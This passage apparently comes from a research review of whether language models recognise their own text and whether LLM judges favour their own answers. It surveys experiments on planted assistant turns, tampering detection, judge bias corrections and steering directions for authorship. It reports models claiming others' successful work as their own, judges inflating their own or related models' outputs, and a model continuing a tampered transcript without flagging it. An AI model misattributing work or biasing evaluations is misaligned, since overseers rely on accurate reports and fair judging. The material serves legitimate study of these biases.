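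A model can classify text it generated as someone else's if the style is unusual, and classify text inserted into its turn as its own if the style is right. It is recognizing a style, perhaps only its usual style as an assistant.

Opus 4.5's explanations fit this, though the reasons it gave may not be the real ones. It mentioned unfamiliar phrasing in 76.6% of the cases where it detected a planted opening. For planted thinking, it pointed to odd structure in 97.0% of cases, mostly the visible thinking block. For complete earlier turns, it mentioned phrasing in 68.5% of cases and a contradiction with its later answer in 50.2%.

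A model can resist text placed in its turn without recognizing that it didn't write it. If the model has a stable preference for indie games, it will tend to give that answer whatever the transcript contains. It then follows its own tendencies over the text in its turn, which is the opposite of what coherence pressure predicts. To find out whether the assistant turn matters, one would have to put the same argument in a user's message and compare how often the model returns to its usual answer.

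The gap between resistance and detection was wider on questions about ethics and the model's own values. With planted thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted in 86.8% of these cases, up from 48.7% on everyday choices, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. It almost never said that the planted text wasn't its own. For example, after a planted answer that waking a niece for school was immoral, it reversed the judgement but treated the answer as its own mistake, describing its first response as absurd overthinking.

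### Hidden tags and successful work

Longer transcripts offer other clues. Wang and colleagues showed six models transcripts of coding work, computer tasks and ordinary chats, some their own and some from other models, and asked who had written the assistant's messages. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on coding work but only 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2 reached 41.0% on coding work and 74.0% on chats. A general ability to recognise one's own text should not depend so much on the material.

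Some models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a record in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and the test had passed, then claimed the work as its own and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all coding work, including most of its own successful fixes.

Another problem was that the test software could attach a hidden tag when it reloaded messages by GPT-5.2. The models saw the tag, but people viewing the transcript didn't. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave these tags as its reason for saying a message wasn't its own. On chats, its attribution rate, apparently the share of "not me" answers, was 34% with the tags and 10% without. On coding work, the rate was 8.5 points lower with the tags, but each version had only 47 records.

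In a last test, 14 models read the same 198 conversations from public collections. In some versions, text from another source had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Opus 4.6 was the best at rating replacement turns as more suspicious than original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80, while GPT-4.1 mini was well below chance at 0.34. None of the original turns came from the tested models, so a model could do well just by finding the turn that didn't match the rest.

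Six of the models had also supplied replacement turns, so the replacement they were judging was sometimes their own text. The source of the replacement made little difference for any tested model. The models therefore seem to have reacted to the mismatch, and they showed no sign of recognising their own writing.

When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, a passage about a programming tool replaced an assistant turn. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100%, but when told to continue the conversation, it did so without mentioning the passage.

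## Measuring whether a judge favours its own text

People who use judge models usually leave out any sign of who wrote the text. The judge receives a question and one or more anonymous answers in a user's message, and one of the answers may be its own. Khullar and colleagues found little special leniency in their version of this setup, but many studies report self-preference. Neither position nor a label identifies the author, so any such preference has to come from the text itself. Measuring it is difficult, since a judge may also prefer its own answer because it is better.

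### Pairwise and single-text judging

In single-text judging, the judge scores each answer separately, for example 8 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Single scores are easy to compare with human scores, but they tend to bunch near the top of the scale. Pairwise judging is better at distinguishing between good answers, but its verdicts can depend on which answer comes first.

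Because a judge may favour an answer for its position, researchers often present each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, record a tie if the judge picks different answers in the two orders. If it picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, they count the answer it picked. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, count a vote for the judge's own answer only if the judge picks it both times. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a self-preference of 0% under either rule, but 50% if the researchers averaged its votes. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly.

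### Separating preference from quality

Suppose a judge gives its own text 8.0 and a rival's text 7.0. Alone, the gap of one point proves nothing. If an independent reference, such as a panel of people, gives the same texts 7.8 and 7.0, most of the gap reflects quality:

excess = (8.0 − 7.0) − (7.8 − 7.0) = 0.2 points.

A judge that scores every text higher by the same amount doesn't affect this result, because the gaps between scores stay the same. However, a judge that spreads its scores more widely than the panel can produce the excess without favouring its own text. If this judge's gaps are always 1.25 times as large as the panel's, the panel's gap of 0.8 becomes 1.0 on the judge's scale, and no excess remains.

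Early work didn't fully deal with these problems. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues were among the first to describe a judge's preference for its own text, which they called self-enhancement bias. They compared how often each model won according to judge models with how often it won according to people. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues object that this work did not specify how the two sets of scores must be related for such a comparison to show bias.

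In *Pride and Prejudice: LLM Amplifies Self-Bias in Self-Refinement*, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a model's bias towards its own text grows when it repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. According to Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Xu's method assumes that models and people distribute their ratings in the same way, which isn't always true.

Overconfidence can also grow during refinement for reasons unrelated to authorship. Suppose every draft deserves a 7, and the model's score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the model keeps a rewrite only when it scores higher than the current draft, it will overrate the draft it keeps by an average of 0.5 points after one rewrite and 0.75 after two. The same would happen if it chose among someone else's drafts.

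### Questions with checkable answers

Chen and colleagues used tasks with verifiable answers, so they didn't need a human reference: 500 maths problems, 1,000 factual questions from the MMLU collection, and programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven fixed rivals, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

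For items where exactly one of the two answers was right, the researchers defined two rates:

justified share = (judge picks its own answer, and it is right) / (judge picks its own answer)

harmful rate = (judge picks its own answer, and it is wrong) / (the rival's answer is right).

The best maths judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a justified share of 97.3%, so when it preferred its own answer, that answer was nearly always correct. But its harmful rate was 86.2%, so it also usually preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong. Across judges, better problem solvers chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also more accurate judges.

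A high justified share is weak evidence of fairness. A judge that always picks its own answer, and is right on 90 of 100 items, has a justified share of 90% without comparing the answers, and its harmful rate is 100%. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B are close to this pattern.

The harmful rate also needs caution because some of the extreme rates probably come from only a few items. Weak rivals rarely solve a maths problem that a much stronger model gets wrong, but Chen and colleagues calculated the rate for each rival and gave every rival equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B had a rate of 100% against five of the weaker rivals, compared with 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small.

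Some of the published rates are also inconsistent with each other. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on only six of the maths problems (1.2%). No count of six or fewer gives the harmful rate of 36.3% reported for that pair. The researchers may have treated ties differently in the two calculations, so it's unsafe to compare a judge's harmful rate with its overall rate of choosing itself.

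Reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate. On maths, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Reasoning may reduce favouritism, or the judge may just find the right answer by working through the problem again.

### Other models' wrong answers

A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, so its harmful rate will be 50% even if it has no self-preference. A judge that misunderstands the problem can have an even higher rate, because its wrong answer would look right to it no matter who wrote it.

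Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. The opposing answer stayed the same. They measured votes as probabilities:

excess = average of [P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer)].

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 0.45 and for others' wrong answers with an average probability of 0.40, the difference is only 0.05. Ordinary judging errors then account for about 89% of the apparent bias (0.40/0.45).

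The researchers applied this test to four earlier experimental designs, including that of Chen and colleagues. They also reproduced the design of *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which covers open-ended tasks and uses a majority vote of three uninvolved judge models to decide which answer is better. In all, they used 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The results below show how much the remaining excess varied:

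| Judge | Task | Votes for its own losing answers | Excess (points) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Factual questions | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

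Roytburg and colleagues conclude that uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The paper's abstract uses the same number for a different claim, about the results that stay statistically significant. But the figure matches the plain average of the relative reductions in the 50 experiments outside news summarisation. In those experiments, judges voted for their own losing answers about 39% of the time on average, and the average excess was about 5 percentage points.

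That average combines different results from different judges. When a judge's excess falls below zero after the correction, the reduction exceeds 100%, as with Llama-3.2-3B on factual questions (167%). Such cases offset those of judges that keep a good part of their preference. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, keeps 20 of its original 54 points on maths. The larger models still tended to show more self-preference after the correction.

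The test also doesn't establish that uncertainty explains the errors. The judges' votes were about as uncertain on their own losing answers as on other models', with a correlation of 0.85 across judges and tasks. But the test shows only that most of the errors are not specific to the judge's own text, and a confident misunderstanding would produce the same result. In a further check, the researchers used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own, and the results were similar but less precise. Because this check holds the mistake constant, it is better evidence that authorship adds little in most cases.

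The test can overcorrect if the replacement is a better text, because two summaries can both lose to a third by very different margins. GPT-4's negative excess on news summaries might mean that it underrates its own summaries, or that the other models' summaries came closer to winning. The researchers found that judges and the models that supplied their replacements had similar overall success rates, but individual pairs of texts could still differ in quality.

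After applying the correction, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced the excess in some cases but increased it in others, particularly for Qwen models. Much of the improvement that Chen and colleagues saw with reasoning may therefore have come from better judgement in general.

### Human scores and model families

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 texts, and then scored all of them. Three trained human annotators scored each text on the same qualities, such as completeness, helpfulness and logical correctness. A regression, a method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, split each judge's score into parts:

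judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the text is its own) + λ (if another model in its family wrote it) + adjustment for the quality being scored + error.

Here β accounts for the judge using a wider or narrower scale than the human annotators, and γ is the self-preference. In the paper's invented example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the annotators score two texts 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's text 0.40 and its own 0.65.

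GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts. Two earlier Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own texts down, especially for faithfulness to the source. A typical bias was small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bias could change which of them came first.

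Noisy human scores could create some of this effect. Suppose a judge's texts are one point better than its rivals', but random annotator errors halve the estimated β from 1 to 0.5. The regression would then attribute half of that advantage to quality and the other half to self-preference. The annotators disagreed on some qualities. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, and agreement was weak after correcting for chance. When the researchers replaced the human scores with average scores from judge models outside the family being tested, they got similar results, so annotator noise probably isn't the whole explanation. Controlling for text length changed almost nothing.

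The GPT and Claude judges also favoured texts by other models in their family, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave texts by Claude 3 Sonnet and the older Claude v2 higher scores than their quality warranted. Models in a family often share training data and methods, so their texts may share features that judges from that family score highly.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates this family preference from self-preference by never having a judge score its own text. It also cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. If so, self-preference may just be the strongest case of a preference for similar text.

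### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues tried to hold quality constant by choosing pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

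Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers compared how often it firmly chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its own answers. In the baseline, they designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders:

self-preference = (share of pairs where the judge firmly chose its own answer) − (share of baseline pairs where it firmly chose the target).

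| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to spot the clearly better of two answers predicted low bias. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

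The baseline that Yang and colleagues subtract doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although they say it does. It includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so a consistent verdict always counts for one target and against the other. The baseline is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge prefers. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but a judge that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers will still appear to favour itself. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might mark its own answers down because it prefers a style that it doesn't usually write in.

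The matching is also less precise than the 0.25-point limit, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. Three human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. When scores are this noisy, a strong model's answer may be better than a weak model's answer with the same score. This can't explain the whole pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote good answers but still tended to reject them.

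To reduce self-preference, the researchers had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This was meant to limit how much a familiar style could influence the whole judgement. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four of the most biased models, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Having the judge explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

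### Judges of image descriptions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in models that process images as well as text. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. All twelve then scored every caption, once with human captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

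The researchers put the average scores in a grid with one row for each writer and one column for each judge. They standardised each column, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, to make lenient and strict judges comparable. They then standardised each row in the same way to remove differences in how highly the judges as a whole rated each writer. A positive value on the diagonal means that a model rated its own captions higher than expected from the other judges' scores.

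All twelve diagonal values were positive, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if each were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. InternVL2.5-8B had the largest value, 3.02. But these values are divided by the standard deviation, so they don't show the size of the bias in points. With twelve judges, the largest possible value is about 3.3, and a model can come close to it with a tiny advantage if the other judges agree closely. The value therefore shows that InternVL2.5-8B stood out from the other judges, but it doesn't show how much its scores would distort a ranking.

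Some related models also favoured one another. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured captions by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suggest that reused components and overlapping training data cause this. They found that a weighted combination of several judges reduced the bias while agreeing with human ratings about as well.

### What the corrections might miss or remove

By every method, the raw rate at which a judge prefers its own text is a poor measure of bias. With most methods, some judges still prefer their own text after correction, but which judges do so varies by method. The captioning study found self-preference in every model, while the others found some judges that were neutral towards their own text or harsh on it. The KAIST study, which replaced prose with selections of story constraints, found no self-preference common to its judges.

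The disagreement may come partly from the corrections, since each one can leave in something other than self-preference or take out some of the real effect:

| Method | What stands in for quality | What it might mistake for self-preference | Real self-preference it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The correct answer | The same misunderstanding when answering and judging | Automatic votes for its own answers that happen to be right |
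| Roytburg and colleagues | Another model's losing answer | A replacement answer that is worse than the judge's own | A preference that also benefits similar answers by other models |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human scores | Real quality that noisy human scores fail to capture | A preference for features that people also overrate |
| Yang and colleagues | Equal scores from two other models | A liking for the style its own answers use | A preference for features that the two scoring models also overrate |
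| Koyama and colleagues | The average of all twelve judges | A liking for a certain kind of caption | A preference that related judges share |

When a judge is used to rank models, any extra points it gives for familiar wording are a real bias and belong in a measure of self-preference, because the judge's own answers will usually benefit more often than its rivals'. If the aim is instead to test whether the judge treats its own text differently because it wrote it, those points are a confound and should be subtracted.

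## Recognising one's own text, and whether recognition causes the preference

A judge could prefer its own anonymous text for three different reasons. It may recognise the text as its own and favour it for that reason. It may find the text familiar, meaning easy to predict, and favour familiar text whoever wrote it. Or it may apply the same standards when it judges as when it writes, so that its own text tends to meet them. Only recognition would make the preference self-directed. The explanations predict different results in these experiments:

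| Experiment | Recognition | Familiarity | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the judge another author's text with the same low perplexity | The judge favours it less than its own | The judge favours it as much as its own | Depends on whether the text meets the judge's standards |
| Convince the judge that another model wrote its text | The preference disappears | No change | No change |
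| Reword the judge's text but keep the content | The preference shrinks if the judge no longer recognises the text | The preference shrinks if the new words are harder to predict | Little change |
| Train the judge to claim another model's text | The preference moves to that text | Little change | Little change |

### Training models to recognise their summaries

The claim that recognition causes self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM, where every article comes with a one-sentence summary written by a person, and CNN/DailyMail, where it comes with a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model then wrote their own summaries.

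In the main test, a model saw an article and two unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and another asked which it preferred. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to its own summary and averaged it over both orders of the summaries. A score of 0.5 means no recognition on the first prompt or no preference on the second. The averaging matters because swapping the order reversed the preferences of GPT-4 in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

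Without training for the task, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance. All three were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. When the researchers showed one summary at a time, only GPT-4 had any real ability to tell its own summaries from others, and it labelled almost every summary, including its own, as someone else's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label every summary as their own.

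Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 of the articles to answer the authorship question correctly, and tested them on the other 500. They never trained the models on the preference question. The table shows average scores for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5 before and after training.

| Model and training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
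|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5, none | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, recognition on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, recognition on CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5, counting vowels on CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

As GPT-3.5 got better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them rose by about as much, even on the collection it had not trained on. Across the fine-tuned models, the relationship between recognition and preference scores was roughly linear. The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker. The paper reports over 90% accuracy for both models after training, but Llama 2's published recognition scores after training on 500 articles range only from 0.45 to 0.79.

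The vowel-counting model in the last row is one of the controls. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models to pick the longer or the more readable summary, to always answer "1", and to answer at random. These models fell on the same line, and the researchers take this as evidence that the relation is not a side effect of fine-tuning.

### What the straight line can establish

The researchers chose what each model trained on, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation between models that already differed. Recognition training raised GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries. The open question is how it did so, since at least two causal chains fit the line:

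training → recognition → preference

training → a habit of picking summaries with certain features → both answers.

The controls make the second chain hard to rule out. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the summary with more vowels has nothing to do with authorship, yet it lowered the model's recognition score on CNN summaries to 0.18 and its preference score to 0.17. The prompts for all the tasks had almost the same layout and asked for only "1" or "2", so the model may have kept picking the summary with more vowels whatever the question was. If its own summaries usually had fewer vowels, both scores would fall.

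Recognition training could leave a similar habit. A model that has learned to pick summaries in its own style may also pick them when asked about quality, without judging that it wrote them. This would explain why the two scores are nearly identical after training. The GPT-3.5 controls that always answered "1" or answered at random don't test this explanation, because averaging over both orders gives them about 0.5 on both questions, so their two scores would match anyway. Some of the matching Llama 2 controls scored well above 0.5 on both questions, although their training had nothing to do with authorship.

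The researchers also considered whether causation might run the other way, with better summaries being easier to recognise. Judges did not prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to the original models' summaries (the average preference was 0.46). This rules out the possibility that training improved the summaries, but not that a model that hasn't been fine-tuned identifies a summary as its own because it rates the summary highly.

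Another of their tests changed the stated source. GPT-4's preference score for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with the true source names shown and 0.32 with the names swapped. On CNN summaries, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the swap did not affect Llama 2 on either collection. Stated authorship can therefore affect a judge's preference, as it did for the judges of story constraints, but the test does not show that judges infer the authorship of unlabelled text and act on it.

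Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their results as initial evidence, and note that they studied only summarisation and had no human ratings to separate favouritism from quality. As indirect evidence of favouritism, they report that when two models judged the same pairs, the models' self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so each must have preferred its own summary in some of the same cases. But two judges with different tastes would also produce this result.

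### Familiar text by anyone

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argue in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that self-preference is a by-product of judges favouring predictable text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models from 2023 judged the same pairs as the people.

Their measure of bias compares how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

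bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one).

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The difference gives it a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clear biases, and three of the weakest models had slightly negative ones.

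This measure can be high even for a judge that always picks the better answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and people pick the better answer 90% of the time. People will then prefer GPT-4's answer in 82% of pairs, and the judge will agree with them in about 99% of those. In the other 18%, half of the people's choices will be mistakes, so the judge will agree with only half. Its bias will be 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. People did prefer GPT-4's answers in about 88% of its pairs, so some of the 0.52 may come from noisy human votes.

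The perplexity test doesn't depend on this measure. For each pair of answers, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity for the judge, then grouped the pairs by the size of that difference. Most of the judges picked the lower-perplexity answer more often as the difference grew, and four of the six small models reacted to this difference more strongly than people did. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted more strongly than people, but they judged only other models' answers because Chatbot Arena had no human votes on their own.

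The researchers then split the pairs by whether one of the answers was the judge's own. When the difference in perplexity was the same, judges picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers, except for two weak models. All the judges had lower average perplexity on their own text.

An invented example shows how this could produce self-preference without recognition. Suppose a judge picks the lower-perplexity answer 70% of the time, whoever wrote it. If its own answer has the lower perplexity in 90% of pairs, it will pick its own answer in

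0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of them. It would give another model's answers the same advantage if they were as predictable.

This test compares equally predictable texts, as a test of authorship must, and the result supports familiarity as the explanation. But the researchers sorted existing answers and did not change their perplexity. An answer may be predictable because it is fluent, conventional in form or free of errors, and the judge may prefer it for those qualities rather than for its predictability. Comparing the judge with people controls for these qualities only to the extent that people value them equally. The researchers also had no perplexity values for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the test leaves out the judge with the largest bias.

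Shared standards explain one case of GPT-4 preferring its own answer better than self-recognition does. A user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may judge answers of similar quality by how well they follow the policies it learned in training. If so, it would also favour another model's answer that opened with the same caveat.

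### A direction for "I wrote this"

Perplexity seems to matter much less when a model has to say whether it wrote something. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested Llama-3-8B on news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations of texts such as Reddit posts. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery of the summary study.)

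At first the model could tell its own text from both human text and other models' text, but much of this ability depended on its texts usually being longer. After the researchers cut all the texts to equal length, it could still tell its own text from human text, but mostly not from other models' text. The task was harder when texts were shown one at a time. The chat model was right in 52% to 66% of these cases, depending on the material, and the base model was at chance.

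The model usually assigned lower perplexity to its own texts than to human ones. On the continuations, choosing the text with the lower perplexity would have identified the model's own in 99% of pairs. But the correlation between perplexity and the model's authorship judgements was only between −0.04 and 0.06 for pairs with human text, and never above 0.16 for any comparison. G. and Lindsey likewise found that a Llama model used one mechanism to process its own text differently and another to report authorship.

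If judges favour low-perplexity text but don't use perplexity to recognise their own text, recognition can't explain why they prefer familiar text. But the two findings come from different models and tasks, so they don't establish this for any one judge.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for what the chat model does use to recognise its own text. They took 290 pairs of texts where the model had correctly identified its own text as its own and the human text as not its own. They averaged the difference in the model's internal values between the two cases and removed the parts linked to particular answer words, such as "yes" or "me". This left a direction along which they could shift these values while the model answered.

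Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written whatever text it was shown, and subtracting it made the model deny it, in both cases up to 100% of the time. In one example, the unaltered model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist. With the direction added, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the direction had no effect on an unrelated yes/no task about people's names, so it doesn't just make the model say yes. Subtracting it strongly enough did have some effect on that task.

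Removing the direction lowered the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%, so the model relies on the direction to claim authorship. But the drop was similar for its own texts and for others', which means this result doesn't show that the direction makes its claims accurate.

The researchers also added the direction at every token of the text the model was reading, but not to its answer. This made the model more likely to identify that text as its own. When the model was shown a pair of texts, they could switch which one it identified as its own.

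It is less clear what the direction represents. Cheerful, conversational texts had the highest values along it, and unpleasant or technical ones had the lowest. Ackerman and Panickssery note that later training teaches a chat model to produce the first kind of text and avoid the second. A direction for "the sort of thing a good assistant writes" would therefore behave much the same way. They also never asked the model which text was better. Adding the direction to one of two equally good texts and asking the model which it prefers would test more directly whether a sense of authorship makes it judge a text more favourably.

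### "Good text is mine"

A model may identify a text as its own because it rates the text highly. Davidson and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, and St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested for it in up to 21 models in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. These included Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are stronger than the judges in the older studies but no longer the newest models. The models answered 250 prompts covering summaries, general conversation, safety questions and coding.

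A model shown one text at a time may give the same answer to everything, as GPT-4 nearly did with news summaries. If only one text in 20 is its own, a model that always answers "not mine" is right 95% of the time. St. Amand and colleagues correct for this with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the model's own texts and other models' texts, so the same model would score 50%.

With this correction, most models were close to chance when judging single texts. Several did much better when choosing between two texts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out their own text in about 80% of cases or more on all four kinds of material, but Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were significantly below chance on several kinds. A model that couldn't recognise its own text would score at chance, so something must have led these two to favour the wrong text.

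Quality could be that reason. The researchers compared accuracy with the difference between the two models' Elo scores, which Arena calculates from people's votes. A model's accuracy rose by about 15 points for every 100 points by which its Elo score exceeded its rival's. For pairs shown in a user's message, the fitted line was roughly

accuracy = 0.60 + 0.15 × (own Elo − rival's Elo) / 100.

The line predicts 90% accuracy against a rival 200 points weaker and 30% against one 200 points stronger, meaning the model would usually claim the stronger rival's text as its own. The researchers also asked the models which text was better. Models that picked their own text more often on this question also picked it more often when asked which text was theirs. Results on one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in results on the other, depending on the material.

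A model judging texts may prefer its own text because it recognises it, or it may claim a text as its own because it thinks that text is better, which requires no knowledge of who wrote it. Either would produce a strong correlation between recognition and preference.

Quality doesn't fully explain this. At equal Elo scores, the fitted accuracy was above 50% for 21 of 23 model versions, and clearly above it for 17. It was 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 72% for Claude Opus 4.1, 53% for GPT-4.1 and 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Elo scores measure overall popularity, so a model could still write better summaries than a rival with the same score. But it would be odd if nearly every model wrote better text than its equals. Each model may find its own text better by its own standards, which would also look like recognition.

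### Why studies disagree about recognition

Bai and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading models in *Know Thyself?* and reached a negative conclusion about self-recognition. According to St. Amand and colleagues, the models saw one text at a time and tended to attribute it to well-known model families, regardless of who had written it. Most were near chance when they had to name the source from many options.

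Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tests. Telling one's own text from a human summary beside it is fairly easy. A model can do it by picking the one that reads like AI writing, so it could pass with no knowledge of its own style. Telling one's own text from another model's is harder, partly because many models have similar training and write alike. The hardest test presents a single text with many possible authors. The model has nothing to compare the text with, so it could fail even if it has some knowledge of its own style.

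A judge that cannot identify its own answer can still favour it because it is predictable to the judge or fits the judge's standards. A negative result on explicit recognition therefore does not show that a judge is impartial.

### Teaching a judge to claim someone else's text

If models prefer their own text because they recognise it, training a judge to recognise a different model's text as its own should shift its preference to that text. St. Amand and colleagues tried this with small versions of GPT-OSS and Qwen. They first trained these models and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise text they had actually written. Recognition usually improved in formats the models had not trained on, such as single texts after training on pairs. On average it also improved on other kinds of material, but less reliably. For example, Qwen got worse at recognising its own summaries.

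The training also made the models prefer their own text when they were asked about quality. The median increase was 25 points for pairs and 7 points for single texts. In a more realistic test, each judge ranked all the models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. After training on pairs of ordinary chat answers, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Other kinds of training had weaker and less consistent effects, and Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of its seven training runs.

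GPT-OSS 20B then learned to claim Qwen's text as its own. As a judge, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, more than it had moved its own answers up after ordinary training. Qwen learned to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B and moved that model's answers up by 0.33 places.

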